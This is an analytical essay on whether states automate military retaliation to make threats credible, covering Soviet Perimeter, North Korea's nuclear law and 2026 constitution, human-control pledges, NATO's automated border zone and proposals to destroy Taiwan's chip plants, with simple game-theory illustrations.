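Blair described a more automatic system than Yarynich did. In his account, a small team had to be present for "certain mechanical procedures", but electronics detected the explosions and the loss of contact, assembled the launch order and sent it. The command rockets then launched automatically, and the nuclear missiles, even those on trucks, launched without help from their local crews. Yarynich insisted that the people in the bunker could launch but did not have to. He also said that before 1985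 the Soviets had designed several systems that needed no human, and that the high command had rejected them all.

Both men describe a crew in the bunker, but they disagree about whether the crew had a decision to make or a procedure to follow. The difference might have been small to an officer working from a checklist. Thompson suggested to Yarynich that any soldier would launch if he were alone underground with evidence that the enemy had just destroyed his country. Yarynich answered that he could not say what he would do himself. His inside knowledge of the system is a reason to prefer his account, but he was also proud of the system and keen to show that it was safe. If he was right about the rejected designs, Soviet commanders could have removed people from the system altogether and chose not to.

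Keeping a person in the bunker would have weakened Soviet deterrence only slightly. If the machinery had a 90 per cent chance of surviving an attack and working, and the officer on duty had a 50 per cent chance of launching, an attacker who knew this would face a 45 per cent chance of retaliation after destroying Moscow. That is about five times the chance needed to deter the challenger in the crisis game. Removing the officer would raise the chance to 90 per cent, but it would also remove the last person who might recognise a false alarm. The increase would matter only against an attacker like the desperate challenger, whose threshold was 64 per cent.

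### A deterrent that nobody announced

Thompson found no evidence that senior officials in the Reagan administration knew about a Soviet doomsday system. George Shultz, secretary of state for most of that presidency, told him he had never heard of it. The Soviet military did not even tell Soviet diplomats, according to Yuli Kvitsinsky, the lead Soviet arms negotiator at the time. Blair and Yarynich began writing publicly about Perimeter only in 1993.

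Thompson attributes the silence partly to a fear that the United States would work out how to disable the system. But Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, told him that the system's main purpose was to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. After American Pershing II missiles arrived in West Germany in December 1983, Soviet planners expected only 10 to 15 minutes between a radar warning and the first impact. A leader afraid of losing the chance to retaliate might launch on a false warning. He could instead switch on Perimeter and wait for explosions, which are far easier to confirm than distant launches.

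In theory, Perimeter gives leaders a reason to wait for stronger evidence of an attack before launching. Suppose they think it equally bad to start a war by mistake and to suffer an attack without retaliating, and that they could not retaliate if they waited. They should launch whenever a warning is more than 50 per cent likely to be real. If Perimeter gives them an 80 per cent chance of retaliating anyway, an early launch makes a difference in only one real attack in five, so they should launch only if that likelihood exceeds 83 per cent.

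The aim of reassuring Soviet leaders is less convincing as an explanation of the secrecy. They would have been just as reassured if Washington had known about the system, and Washington might have been more cautious. Fear of sabotage explains the secrecy better. The claim about restraint also comes from insiders speaking decades later, who may have been describing a benefit the designers had not intended. The reassurance also carried a risk, because Perimeter would be switched on only in a crisis, when Blair thought an accidental launch was most likely.

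The United States dealt with the same fear of decapitation mainly by relying on people. From 1961 to 1990 it kept a command aircraft in the air at all times, with a crew that could give the launch order if the command centres on the ground were destroyed. It also had command rockets and sensors for detecting nuclear explosions, but Thompson writes that it never combined them into an automatic system because it feared accidents. Blair adds that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s American commanders had authority to retaliate in much the same conditions that would have triggered Perimeter. The American government told the Soviets all about the aircraft, so it got the benefit of publicity without building an automatic system.

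### "Dead Hand" as a Russian signal

In 2009 Yarynich wanted Russia to use Perimeter openly as a deterrent, which the Soviet Union had not done. He said the system was still in service and engineers were continuously upgrading it. Podvig, who reconstructed the American false alarms of 1980, told Thompson that it was by then "just another cog in the machine". Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the rocket forces, said in 2018 that Perimeter still worked and had even improved, but that it could launch only the missiles that had survived the enemy's first strike. If he was right, Perimeter depends on other measures to protect the missiles.

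The best-known Russian threat to invoke the "Dead Hand" by name came from Dmitry Medvedev, a former president who was then deputy chairman of the Security Council. On 31 July 2025, during a public quarrel with Donald Trump over American demands about Ukraine, he reminded Trump in an online post how dangerous the system could be. The next day Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "appropriate regions". Medvedev did not claim that the system had been switched on or say what would trigger it, so his post committed Russia to nothing. Trump's reply was a show of force, but one online argument is weak evidence of how either government would behave in a real crisis.

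### North Korea's "automatic" strike

North Korea has come closer to doing what the theory describes. Under a September 2022 law, if a hostile attack endangers the command system for its nuclear forces, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance. State media published the text, and the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* interprets the clause as meant to deter a strike on Kim Jong Un by showing that his death would not disable the arsenal. South Korea openly plans for precision strikes on the North's missile launchers and leadership, a concept it calls "Kill Chain".

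The clause applies even if the attack is not nuclear, when people might well doubt the threat to retaliate. If conventional missiles killed Kim, his surviving subordinates would be in the position of the defender in the crisis game. They could make terms and perhaps live, or launch and see their country destroyed. *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022), published on 38 North, a website about North Korea, makes a similar point about handing authority to a successor, who might choose to survive by not retaliating. A rule that leaves the survivors no choice addresses doubts about their will to retaliate as well as about their communications.

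That analysis sets out five ways in which Kim could make sure that launch orders got through without him.

| Model | How it would work | Main problem for Kim |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Commanders receive an order that he prepared in advance | It is inflexible, and enemies who think they can stop the order have a strong reason to target him |
| Devolution | A named successor takes over | The successor may not retaliate, or may become a rival |
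| Delegation | Kim orders a launch and officers settle the details | He may decide too late, or die first |
| Pre-delegation | Officers may launch if they lose contact with him | They may launch by mistake, and he has admitted that others are fit to decide |
| Hybrid | Only selected units, probably those with short-range weapons, get such authority | The same dangers, but in fewer units |

38 North placed North Korea's 2022 law closest to the automatic model. "Automatic" here most likely meant a standing order to fire whatever weapons were available from chosen sites at chosen targets, with no review by surviving leaders. It did not mean that a computer would launch the missiles. The order would therefore resemble Norway's 1949 directive to its officers more than Kahn's doomsday machine, and its credibility would depend on whether the officers obeyed.

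Other parts of the law also suggest a role for human judgement. No sensor can measure whether a command system is "in danger", so a person has to judge it. The law also creates a command organisation, whose members Kim appoints, to help him make decisions and carry them out. *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, published by APLN, a network of Asia-Pacific security specialists, suggests that this body might weigh political and economic considerations as well as military ones, which a fixed rule would not do.

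If North Korea's enemies doubted that the order would get through in wartime, the clause might do little to deter them. Kim might then feel pressure to use his weapons early, before he lost them. The 2022 law allows such a pre-emptive strike if he thinks an attack is imminent.

### What the 2026 constitution changed

In February 2026 Israel, with American support, killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and about 40 senior military officials. North Korea revised its constitution the following month, and several news outlets reported that the constitution now required an automatic nuclear strike if Kim Jong Un was killed. Bulin's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* makes this claim in its headline, but the article places the automatic clause in the older nuclear law.

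Article 89 of North Korea's constitution, as translated in the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026), gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and adds that he "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces" to the state nuclear command organisation. This is nearly the opposite of an automatic strike, because the people Kim delegates to could decide not to launch. He also does not have to delegate.

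Andrei Lankov, a North Korea specialist at Kookmin University in Seoul, thinks the revision would make an officer feel legally bound to retaliate. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : comment l'assassinat de Khamenei a poussé Kim Jong-un dans ses retranchements* (2026) quotes him and, like Bulin's headline, treats the strike as a constitutional duty. A legal duty may well make an officer more willing to retaliate, but after Kim's death the officer could reasonably wonder who would enforce it. According to the same article, South Korean intelligence did not specify whether North Korea had any working technical mechanism for an automatic launch.

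Analysts disagree about how new the delegation clause is. The Institute for the Study of War says North Korea had never mentioned delegating nuclear authority before. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) says the clause probably just makes public a plan that had existed for years, and that the 2022 law already contained it. But in its own 2022 analysis, 38 North found nothing in the law to suggest that Kim meant to pass on launch authority. The wording of the law supports the 2022 reading, although North Korea's secret war plans may not match its published laws.

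North Korea was also oddly slow to publish the clause if it wanted to frighten anyone with it. The South Korean government released the revised constitution in May, but North Korea posted the full text only in November (Reddy, 2026, *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*). The delay may have had nothing to do with nuclear weapons, since the revision also dropped the goal of reunification with the South, and the constitution had been offline since March 2024 (Cole, 2026, *North Korea drops new constitution*).

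### Applying the test

| Arrangement | Did the owner publicise it? | Who could still prevent a launch? | What would set it off? | Likely motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Perimeter | No | Leaders, by leaving it off, and probably the crew in the bunker | Nuclear explosions and loss of contact with the General Staff | Assured retaliation |
| American command aircraft | Yes | The crew | Destruction of the command centres on the ground | Assured retaliation, with publicity to strengthen deterrence |
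| North Korea's 2022 law | Yes | Kim while he is in control, and officers who disobey | An attack that endangers nuclear command, even a conventional one | Both credibility and assured retaliation |
| North Korea's 2026 constitution | Yes, but after about eight months | Kim, or the people to whom he delegates | Not stated | Mostly assured retaliation |
| Medvedev's 2025 post | Yes | Russia's leaders, as before | Not stated | Intimidation, without a new commitment |

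The North Korean law is the only case that is both public and tied to a threat people would otherwise doubt, and there is no good evidence that an automated system exists to carry out that threat. Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode would have been a better example of automating retaliation to be believed, since a president would announce it in a crisis, but it remained a proposal.

Some government may have a secret, fully automatic system, but it would not be using that system to make its threats believed.

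### Promises to keep humans in control

Several nuclear powers have publicly promised to keep humans in control of nuclear use instead of threatening automated retaliation. The American Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar statement that year. Biden and Xi agreed on human control in November 2024, and in December Congress wrote into the annual defence act that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders. India's delegate, Manish Tewari, told a UN committee in October 2026 that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls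 and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

These promises are not very binding. A new president can replace a posture review, the understanding between Biden and Xi is not a treaty, and Congress adopted a statement of policy but did not ban spending. None of them lets a foreign inspector check what is connected to the missiles.

The UN General Assembly tried to set a more general standard in 2025 with a resolution demanding that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications, including systems that use AI. According to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 118 countries voted for it, 9 voted against and 44 abstained. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea.

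Washington, London and Paris voted against a text close to their own policy, but their votes are poor evidence of a plan to automate. The text's demand covered the whole command system, not just the decision to launch, and the text included the goal of totally eliminating nuclear weapons. A government could object to either and still intend to keep a person in charge of launches. The votes do suggest that these governments would rather set their own rules.

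Support for wider rules has weakened among some important states. Only North Korea and Russia opposed a resolution on military AI in a UN committee vote in 2024, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The United States joined them in opposing the following year's resolution, which 167 countries supported.

Diplomacy in 2026 produced no binding rule either. The review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). Separate talks on autonomous weapons in general ended in November with an agreement to discuss a possible accord for up to two more years. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that around 100 countries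 backed regulation, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it.

Even a binding promise might rule out less than it appears to. If Yarynich described Perimeter correctly, a human in a bunker would have made the final decision, so the system could have met India's principle. Delegating the decision to a general in advance would also meet it. Such promises mainly rule out a fully automatic system, which no government has publicly shown it has.

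Still, after years of promising that humans will decide, a government will find it harder to convince an adversary in a crisis that a computer has taken over. In the crisis game, if such a promise cut the adversary's estimate of the chance that a computer is in control from 10 to 5 per cent, a bluff that would have worked would fail.

### Why leaders keep the decision

Leaders have good reasons to accept that drawback, because an automatic system might start a war by accident and would often add little to the deterrence they already have.

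An automatic system might appeal to a ruler like Kim because it could not be used by a rival within his command to replace him. He has replaced his senior commanders far more often than his father and grandfather did, and naming a successor could create a rival. But the system would take the decision to retaliate away from him as well as from his generals. A cyberattack or a damaged cable could trigger it by making the command system appear to be in danger while he was alive and trying to negotiate. He would also have to trust the engineers who maintained it.

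Yarynich praised Perimeter because it removed "unique responsibility" from politicians and the military. But it moved that responsibility to an officer in a bunker, and leaders could keep it themselves by leaving the system off. Kim's new power to delegate would similarly let him wait until a crisis to decide whom to trust, and the Institute for the Study of War is unsure whether he would be willing to delegate even then.

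## Do states automate conventional defences to be believed?

No nuclear power has publicly taken people out of the decision to launch, but navies have let machines fire on their own since around 1980. These machines mostly shoot at incoming missiles, and their mistakes do far less harm than a nuclear war would. The test for nuclear systems also applies here. If governments had automated these weapons to make threats more credible, one would expect them to advertise the automatic setting and make it hard to switch off, but on the whole they have done neither.

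### Ships, missiles and sentry guns

Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun with its own radar, which American warships carry as a last defence against missiles. In automatic mode it finds a missile, classifies it as a threat and shoots at it without waiting for an order. Aegis, the radar and weapons-control system on larger American warships, also has an automatic mode that launches interceptors at anything matching criteria the crew has entered.

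The obvious reason to automate these defences is that crews have little time to respond. A missile that skims the waves may come into a ship's radar view only about 25 kilometres away. It then arrives in about 80 seconds if it flies just below the speed of sound, or about 30 seconds at two and a half times the speed of sound. A crew facing several at once could not discuss each one.

Automation makes conventional defences faster, but as with blocking a cyberattack, there is no credibility problem for it to solve. Crews can also switch the automatic mode off, and they might want to because the system can mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat, as a Patriot battery did when it shot down a British Tornado in 2003.

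South Korea's sentry guns are a less clear case. In 2006 Samsung Techwin unveiled the SGR-A1, a gun with cameras and heat sensors for spotting intruders, and the army later tested a few near the border with North Korea. The usual argument for it was that guards get tired and South Korea has fewer and fewer young men to conscript. Accounts differ on whether the gun could fire without a soldier's approval. Another South Korean manufacturer, DoDAAM, said that its gun could originally fire by itself, but that customers had asked for safeguards because they feared mistakes.

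A government that wanted infiltrators to fear an automatic gun would have had little reason to leave unclear whether the gun could fire on its own. The publicity may have been meant to frighten them anyway, but that is an outsider's inference, and infiltrators already expected South Korean soldiers to shoot.

### The minefield as a simple commitment

A minefield meets the conditions for commitment better than most software. The defender can mark it with fences and signs, so the enemy knows it is there. Clearing it takes much longer than laying it, so the defender cannot reverse the decision during a crisis. Once the mines are laid, nobody has to decide to set them off.

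Mines also avoid some of the problems of a large automated response. They don't threaten anyone who stays out, and entering a minefield risks a few lives rather than a nuclear war. The danger begins with the first step, so mines can protect even a small slice of territory. But an attacker can clear a path through a minefield or go around it, and mines do little to stop an army unless other weapons cover them.

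With both mines and autonomous weapons, a person chooses the place and the trigger in advance, and nobody chooses the victim. A mine cannot tell an invading soldier from a child or one of the defender's own retreating troops, and it may still work decades after the war. A modern autonomous weapon can distinguish targets better, but it may also move, and an enemy may not know what triggers it.

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 forbids automatic triggers on anti-personnel mines. It bans mines that go off when someone approaches or touches them, but not mines that a soldier sets off on command.

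Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the mine ban convention between December 2025 and February 2026. When the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states recommended withdrawal in March 2025, they said it would send a clear message that their countries were ready to use every necessary measure to defend themselves, so they did want to be believed. But they also said they wanted to give their forces flexibility and freedom of choice, which is nearly the opposite of committing them to a response in advance. A state that stockpiles mines can still decide not to lay them.

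The treaty's rules gave them another reason to leave early. Withdrawal takes six months, and if the country is at war when that period ends, it has to wait until the war is over. A government that waited for an invasion to withdraw could not have used the mines legally in that war.

### NATO's automated zone

NATO's Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative is the largest current plan of this kind. Thomas Lowin, a German general at the alliance's Land Command, described it in January 2026 as an "automated zone" in which sensors would detect enemy forces and activate drones, robots and air defences. NATO aimed to have it working by the end of 2027, according to AFP's *NATO wants 'automated' defences along borders with Russia* (2026). TechRadar's *NATO wants thousands of AI drones guarding its borders* reports that it would cover about 3,500 kilometres of border.

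Lieutenant Colonel Sam Rosenberg, who led the development of the plan for the US Army in Europe, explained its purpose in *Interview with Sam Rosenberg* (Manea, 2026). He expects that within about two years of a ceasefire in Ukraine, Russia will be able to mass more troops on the border than NATO has there. Under the plan, machines would find the invaders, disrupt them and help to destroy them until the odds were good enough for NATO's soldiers to counterattack. He said that drones, unlike soldiers, are easy to replace. Major Ben Schiff, who manages the plan's data network, gave TechRadar another reason for automating the flying: "we don't have a million pilots".

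These reasons concern speed, numbers and casualties. Jamming is another reason to automate, since a drone that can navigate on its own is still useful after it loses its radio link. Rosenberg lists resistance to electronic warfare among the problems still to solve.

NATO does want Russia to know about the zone. In October 2026 its top commander, General Alexus Grynkewich, set out the plan in a speech in Poland. According to Mint's *NATO’s Top Commander Lays Out Plan to Thwart a Russian Attack*, American officers said the overall objective was for President Putin to look at the defences and conclude "not today". But NATO is telling Russia that an attack would fail. Rosenberg calls this deterrence by denial and contrasts it with NATO's earlier reliance on punishing Russia after an incursion.

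The officers also express some worry about NATO's will to respond. Rosenberg fears that Russia will seize land before the allies can make a collective decision, then use nuclear threats to keep it. In Defense News' *NATO eastern deterrence strategy takes shape around autonomous zone* (2026), Brigadier General Jamie Murray, deputy commander of the Estonian Division, described the hardest case as Putin "gambling that NATO doesn't react" while "nibbling" at a member's territory. A zone that fired by itself would remove that gamble, which an outsider might reasonably suspect is part of its appeal.

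None of the officers quoted gives this as a reason for automation, though, and several describe a system that would not do it. Lowin said any decision to use lethal weapons would "always be under human responsibility". Brigadier General Chris Gent told Defense News that NATO countries still differ over whether to let autonomous sensors fire weapons. Rosenberg lists "autonomy authorities" among the gaps, but thinks they are solvable and that producing enough machines is harder.

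If governments hesitate to let it fire, even a defence that works could be weakened. Suppose Russia gains 10 from a successful land grab and loses 15 from a failed one, so it should hold back if its chance of success is below 60 per cent. Suppose the zone defeats 70 per cent of incursions if governments let it fire in time, and none if they don't. With a 50 per cent chance of timely permission, Russia succeeds 65 per cent of the time and should attack. With a 70 per cent chance, it succeeds 51 per cent of the time and should hold back. Governments could make timely permission more likely by giving local commanders clear orders in advance, without leaving the decision to a machine.

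### Does a signal need lives at stake?

Murray also said that NATO had moved on from the tripwire force, a small garrison whose soldiers' deaths are meant to bring in the rest of the army. In *Death Without Deterrence, or Why Tripwire Forces Are Not Enough*, the political scientists Dan Reiter and Paul Poast say that such forces are surprisingly bad at deterring aggression.

In *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021), Reiter and Poast argue that a small force is unlikely to stop an attacker from seizing its objective and fortifying its position, and that its soldiers' deaths may not be enough to provoke a wider intervention. Troops deter if there are enough of them to change the local balance of power. One of their cases is the United States' successful effort to deter North Korea in 1949. American combat troops left South Korea that summer, and the North invaded a year later.

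Researchers disagree about whether small tripwire forces make threats credible. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, argues that even a small force makes it hard for its government to back down, because nationalism makes the losses hard to ignore. In *Being There*, Gartzke and Kagotani (2017) used data since the Second World War and found that American forces on an ally's territory strengthened deterrence, while forces that were only nearby were associated with more failures. Troops on an ally's territory could deter because their deaths would put pressure on their government to respond or because they can fight, and the finding is consistent with both explanations.

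Stationing machines might be a weaker signal than stationing troops, because machines can fight but cannot be killed. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the estimated 150 deaths would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He probably would not have said this if Iran had killed a crew. *The Digital Maginot Line* (Ferguson, 2019), by a US Army intelligence officer, similarly argues that relying on autonomous weapons on land supports the claim by some of al-Qaeda's founders that America is a "paper tiger".

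However, machines can also make a government more willing to fight, because it loses less by fighting. Suppose an enemy has seized a border district. The defender would lose 20 by giving it up and 30 by fighting a conventional war to recover it.

| First line of defence | Payoff from conceding | Payoff from fighting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −20 | −30 | Concede |
| Small garrison whose deaths enrage the public | −35 | −30 | Fight |
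| Small garrison whose deaths cause less anger | −25 | −30 | Concede |
| Machines that badly weaken the invasion | −20 | −15 | Fight |

The second and third rows show the disagreement about tripwires, which is over how angry the public would be. In the last row, nobody has died and conceding is no more painful than before, but the defender fights because it expects to win with few losses. Slantchev found that mobilisation works in much the same way. If the machines fail, the defender is back in the first row, and the enemy has learned little about whether the defender would send soldiers.

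In an alliance, the lost drones may also belong to countries other than the one whose commitment is in doubt. Rosenberg said that the units running the uncrewed zone would be largely Finnish, Polish, Baltic, German and Dutch, not American. Moscow could therefore infer very little from the loss of their drones about whether the United States would come. NATO is keeping its multinational battlegroups in the region, so the zone adds to the troops there instead of replacing them.

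There is a little evidence on how people interpret such choices. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a RAND report, describes a wargame in which people and machines made decisions. Players put their systems on different autonomous settings to show resolve, according to the summary in DefenceTalk's *Future of War Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. The summary adds that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones "may not be seen as a reduced security commitment".

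The players' use of the settings resembles manufactured risk, and the machines' speed did cause unintended escalation in the game. But the wargame shows only that players thought of using autonomy as a signal. A real opponent might not notice the setting, or might expect its owner to change it back. RAND also warns that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding human signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis. A show of resolve could therefore fail if an enemy's automated systems misread it, even if the enemy's leaders would have understood it.

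### Taiwan's chip plants

*Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021) makes the clearest proposal outside nuclear strategy to use a mechanism as a commitment. It suggests that Taiwan threaten to destroy the plants of TSMC, the world's most important chipmaker, if China invades. McKinney and Harris thought China could probably conquer the island even if the United States intervened, so they wanted a punishment that did not depend on American willingness to fight. In 2020 China made only 6 per cent of the chips it used, and losing Taiwan's chips would badly damage its economy.

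The threat has the same weakness as the one in the crisis game. Once Chinese troops had landed, destroying the plants would not drive them out, and it would ruin an industry that the Taiwanese would still depend on. McKinney and Harris recognised that Beijing might not believe the threat. They suggested that "an automatic mechanism might be designed", which a confirmed invasion would trigger. They did not say who or what would confirm the invasion. If it were an official, that official could still decide to save the plants.

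The precedent cited is Sweden, which threatened during the Second World War to wreck its iron-ore mines if Germany invaded. Germany never invaded, but it was buying the ore from Sweden, so it had less to gain from an invasion even without the threat.

A common objection to Taiwan threatening to destroy its chip plants is that Beijing wanted the island long before anyone made chips there. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* argues that if China did invade, its political aims would already have outweighed the economic costs. McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, answers that the plants are still among the costs and benefits, even if they are not the main one. Suppose conquest is worth 10 to Beijing. If losing the chips would cost it 8, even certain destruction would not deter it. If losing them would cost it 15, the threat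 deters it only if Beijing thinks Taiwan is more than 67 per cent likely to carry it out.

That threshold is far higher than the 9 per cent needed for a nuclear threat in the original game. A punishment this mild has to be nearly certain to deter, so automation has more to add. McKinney points out that American export controls weaken the threat by pushing China to make its own chips. If China's loss from going without Taiwan's chips fell from 15 to 11, Beijing would have to be 91 per cent sure of their destruction to be deterred.

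Michèle Flournoy, a former US under secretary of defense, objected that destroying TSMC would cost the world economy $2 trillion in the first year. McKinney replies that an invasion would cause enormous damage anyway. This is a fair answer if there is an invasion, but an automatic mechanism might also go off without one. On Flournoy's figure, a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of that happening would mean an expected loss of $2 billion a year.

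Other critics said there was no need to destroy anything, because China could not run the machines without parts from ASML, their Dutch manufacturer. McKinney thinks Chinese engineers would eventually run them without ASML, and that this reassurance almost invites China to take the plants.

Another way to deal with Taiwan's reluctance is to have someone else destroy TSMC. Elbridge Colby, whom Trump nominated as the Pentagon's policy chief, has argued that the task should not be left to Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump nominee favors destroying TSMC fabs if China invades Taiwan*. But senior Taiwanese leaders had already denounced the idea of the United States bombing the company, and the threat is not very persuasive because it needs their cooperation.

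In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML could switch off its most advanced machines remotely, and that the Dutch government had practised this. McKinney prefers this method because it avoids accidental triggering and involves a third party, which he thinks makes the threat more credible. But the shutdown would not be automatic, since people at ASML or in the Dutch government could decide against it, and China might prevent the command from arriving. Fifteen fibre-optic cables connect Taiwan to the internet, and Chinese ships have already cut the two that serve its outlying islands of Matsu. Engineers could program the machines to shut down whenever they lost contact with the Netherlands, but then a ship that accidentally cut cables with its anchor might stop much of the world's chip production.

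### Why denial is easier to demonstrate

Exercises can make a threat to defeat an attack more believable. By letting Russia watch them, NATO can show that its drones can find and hit targets. Russia has no reason to doubt that Latvians would want to stop an invasion of Latvia. Automation deters mostly by making that defence faster and cheaper.

If Taiwan threatened to destroy its best factories, a drill could prove that the explosives or the off switch worked, but Beijing would still have to guess whether anyone would use them. An automatic mechanism is meant to remove that uncertainty, which is why it suits punishment better than denial. Yet nearly all the working systems in these cases are for denial, and people would still decide whether to use the shut-off that ASML reportedly has.
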